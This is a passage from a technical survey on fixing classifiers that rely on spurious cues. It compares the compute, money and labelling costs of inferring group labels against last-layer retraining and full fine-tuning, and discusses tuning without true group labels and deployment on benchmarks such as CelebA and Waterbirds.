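Captioning is usually the slowest part of inferring groups. Kim and colleagues timed five captioning models on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The last two columns show these times multiplied by the number of images in CelebA.

| Captioning model | Seconds per image | Validation set | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 0.13 | 0.7 hours | 5.9 hours |
| BLIP | 0.20 | 1.1 hours | 9.0 hours |
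| CoCa | 0.34 | 1.9 hours | 15.4 hours |
| BLIP-2 | 0.56 | 3.1 hours | 25.3 hours |
| LLaVA | 1.90 | 10.5 hours | 85.9 hours |

B2T avoids most of this computation by captioning only misclassified validation images. Captioning the roughly 65 misclassified waterbirds takes between eight seconds and two minutes. LADDER captions the whole validation set, and LBC, which scores every noun and adjective, captions the whole training set.

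CLIP can assign the group labels without captions. It embeds each image once, and after that a new description needs only a few text embeddings and some dot products. Labelling all of CelebA's training images for Group DRO therefore takes 162,770 passes through CLIP. This is 0.7% of the compute for a 50-epoch training run if CLIP uses as much compute per image as ResNet-50, or 13% if it uses 20 times as much.

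Whether labelling costs more than retraining depends on the time per image. If a graphics card completes $r$ forward passes a second and training lasts $E$ epochs, labelling the whole training set takes longer than one full-network run when the time per label exceeds

$$t=\frac{3E}{r}$$

With 50 epochs and an assumed 1,000 passes a second, full fine-tuning takes 0.15 seconds per training image, or 6.8 hours in total. Captioning every training image would take longer than that with any model in the table except ClipCap. Last-layer retraining takes about a thousandth of a second per held-out image, so labelling nearly always takes longer than retraining.

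The language model accounts for little of the cost. Ghosh and colleagues put their total bill at about $28 for all the classifiers they studied. Finding hypotheses for one classifier on each of six datasets cost $2.51 with GPT-4o, $0.32 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.05 with Llama 3.1 70B. The GPT-4o figure looks doubtful, since GPT-4o used slightly fewer tokens than Claude but cost 15 times as much. These are 2024 models, but newer prices would hardly matter, because GPT-4o used only about 37,500 input and output tokens in total, which would cost less than $4 even at $100 per million.

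These amounts don't include captions. Commercial captioners such as GPT-4o, which gave LADDER its best results on the image benchmarks, add a cost for every image. If each image used 500 tokens at $4 per million, captioning would cost about $40 for CelebA's validation set and $330 for its training set.

The choice of repair matters most when humans label the groups. At five seconds per image, labelling gender takes about 28 hours for the CelebA validation set and 226 hours for the training set. DFR can work with fewer labels because the class is already known. Someone could label the roughly 3,000 blond validation images to find the 182 men, then about 400 non-blond images to find 182 of each gender. This takes less than five hours, but it provides only one balanced sample instead of ten different ones.

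A person can also check the labels that a model assigns. At the 2.9% error rate from the earlier example, CLIP would label about 260 validation images "blond man", and a third of those labels would be wrong. A person could check them all in 22 minutes. The same check on the training set would cover about 2,000 images and take almost three hours. Neither check would find the blond men whom CLIP labelled as women.

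### Data

Last-layer retraining uses less compute but needs labelled examples that the feature extractor hasn't seen. AFR holds out 20% of the training set for this, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge may weaken the features slightly. They found the results fairly insensitive to the exact split. Losing these examples is most serious for rare groups. On Waterbirds, the split removes about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land from feature learning.

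DFR uses the validation set instead, so the network can still learn from all the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group-labelled validation data should use it to improve the model, not just to tune it. But the validation set then has to serve both purposes, and on CelebA the half that DFR uses to choose its penalty has only about 91 blond men.

The smallest group also limits how much of the data DFR can use at once. MultiNLI has 82,462 validation pairs, but only 613 are entailments with a negation word. With six groups, each balanced sample contains 3,678 pairs, or 4.5% of the total. Collecting 100 more of these entailments would add 600 pairs to each sample, but collecting more pairs from only the other groups would add none. Full-network Group DRO can use every training example, although it too has few from the rare group.

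### Choosing settings without true group labels

A method can use group labels for training, for tuning (choosing settings and stopping points), or for both. Most comparisons leave out the labels used for tuning. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) marks the two uses separately in its comparison of methods, and marks Group DRO for both. AFR and JTT use group labels only for tuning.

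The labels used for tuning may matter more than those used for training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports that training labels can be imprecise as long as worst-group loss on validation data guides the tuning. When one of the method's regularization terms was removed, the predicted training labels were poor on three datasets, but worst-group validation accuracy was less affected. This evidence is limited because the method tunes on the validation data and may overfit them.

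Tuning by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy requires no group labels, but it can select the wrong model. Project-Probe-Aggregate, the light fine-tuning method for CLIP, has a setting $\tau$ for how much extra margin minority groups get. Zhu and colleagues found that average accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose from 0 to 2, while worst-group accuracy was generally best near 1. Tuning by average accuracy would therefore choose $\tau=0, which turns the correction off. Their theory predicts an optimum of 1, so here one could fix $\tau$ in advance.

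Few methods have such a prediction, and a good value for one dataset can be a poor one for another. Qiu and colleagues ran AFR with fixed values of $\gamma$, which sets how strongly it favours misclassified examples, and no other tuning:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| $\gamma=4$ | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| $\gamma=8$ | 84.1% | 61.0% |

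Someone who copied the best Waterbirds value would lose nine points on CelebA.

Inferred groups are the obvious alternative, but they can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of the images in the inferred minority group really belong to the majority. Model A is right on 70% of true minority images and 98% of majority images, and model B on 80% and 84%. In the inferred minority group, A scores 84% and B scores 82%, so tuning selects A, although B's true worst-group accuracy is ten points higher. The ranking is correct only if the precision $p$ of the inferred group satisfies

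$$10p>14(1-p)$$

which means above 58%. The example assumes that the wrongly included images are typical of the majority.

If the groups are based on the wrong description, such as whether a bird is flying, the validation score won't show that the model still depends on the background. The same labelling model usually assigns both the training and validation groups, so its mistakes appear in both and can inflate the score.

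Even with correct labels, accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. If true accuracy is 88%, an estimate from 91 blond men has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies predictors that must do well on many groups, recommends tuning for the target measure when validation data are plentiful. With little data, tuning for overall loss worked better in its experiments because worst-group loss varied too much. Tuning for overall loss is risky when there are spurious correlations, because a model can lower that loss by relying on the misleading cue.

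For data with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) proposes choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. In its tests with greater group diversity, this gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group. This approach could suit LADDER or B2T when they produce many groups, though it can't correct wrong labels.

Full fine-tuning is more vulnerable to all of these problems. Poor regularization can leave Group DRO no better than ERM on CelebA, whereas removing DFR's penalty lowers its score there by about two points. Full fine-tuning with early stopping also requires choosing among the saved epochs of every run, while DFR requires choosing among only seven penalties. With more candidates, the best one is more likely to have scored well on the validation images partly by luck, although neighbouring epochs are too similar to count as separate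 candidates.

A few true labels may be enough for a method that uses them only for tuning. Qiu and colleagues found that AFR achieved nearly all of its improvement on Waterbirds with 0.5% of the labelled validation set, about five images. DFR, which has to fit its last layer to those images, did worse than ERM. But AFR's search covered only values of $\gamma$ from 4 to 20, nearly all of which work well on Waterbirds, so the choice made with those five labels mattered little. An unfamiliar dataset would require a wider search and more labels to choose well.

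### Storage and deployment

A two-class last layer for ResNet-50 takes up about 16 kilobytes, and the rest of the network about 94 megabytes. Ten alternative last layers therefore need about 160 kilobytes of storage, while ten fully fine-tuned networks need almost a gigabyte. The saved features for CelebA's validation set take up about 163 megabytes, more than a full network, but one can delete them after fitting.

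Last-layer retraining is easy to undo by restoring the old layer. It leaves the network's features unchanged, so other classifiers that share them behave as before. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so every system that depends on them needs retesting.

The repaired classifier needs new tests after either method. DFR lowers average accuracy on Waterbirds by about four points, and the new model will misclassify some images that the old one got right. Any threshold for acting on a prediction may also need adjusting. After last-layer retraining, these tests can run in seconds on saved test features, whereas a fully fine-tuned network has to process every test image again.

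LADDER needs more testing than DFR, because the tests have to cover its rule for choosing a last layer as well as the layers themselves. Adding a hypothesis later can also redirect images that another layer used to handle, even if the existing layers haven't changed.
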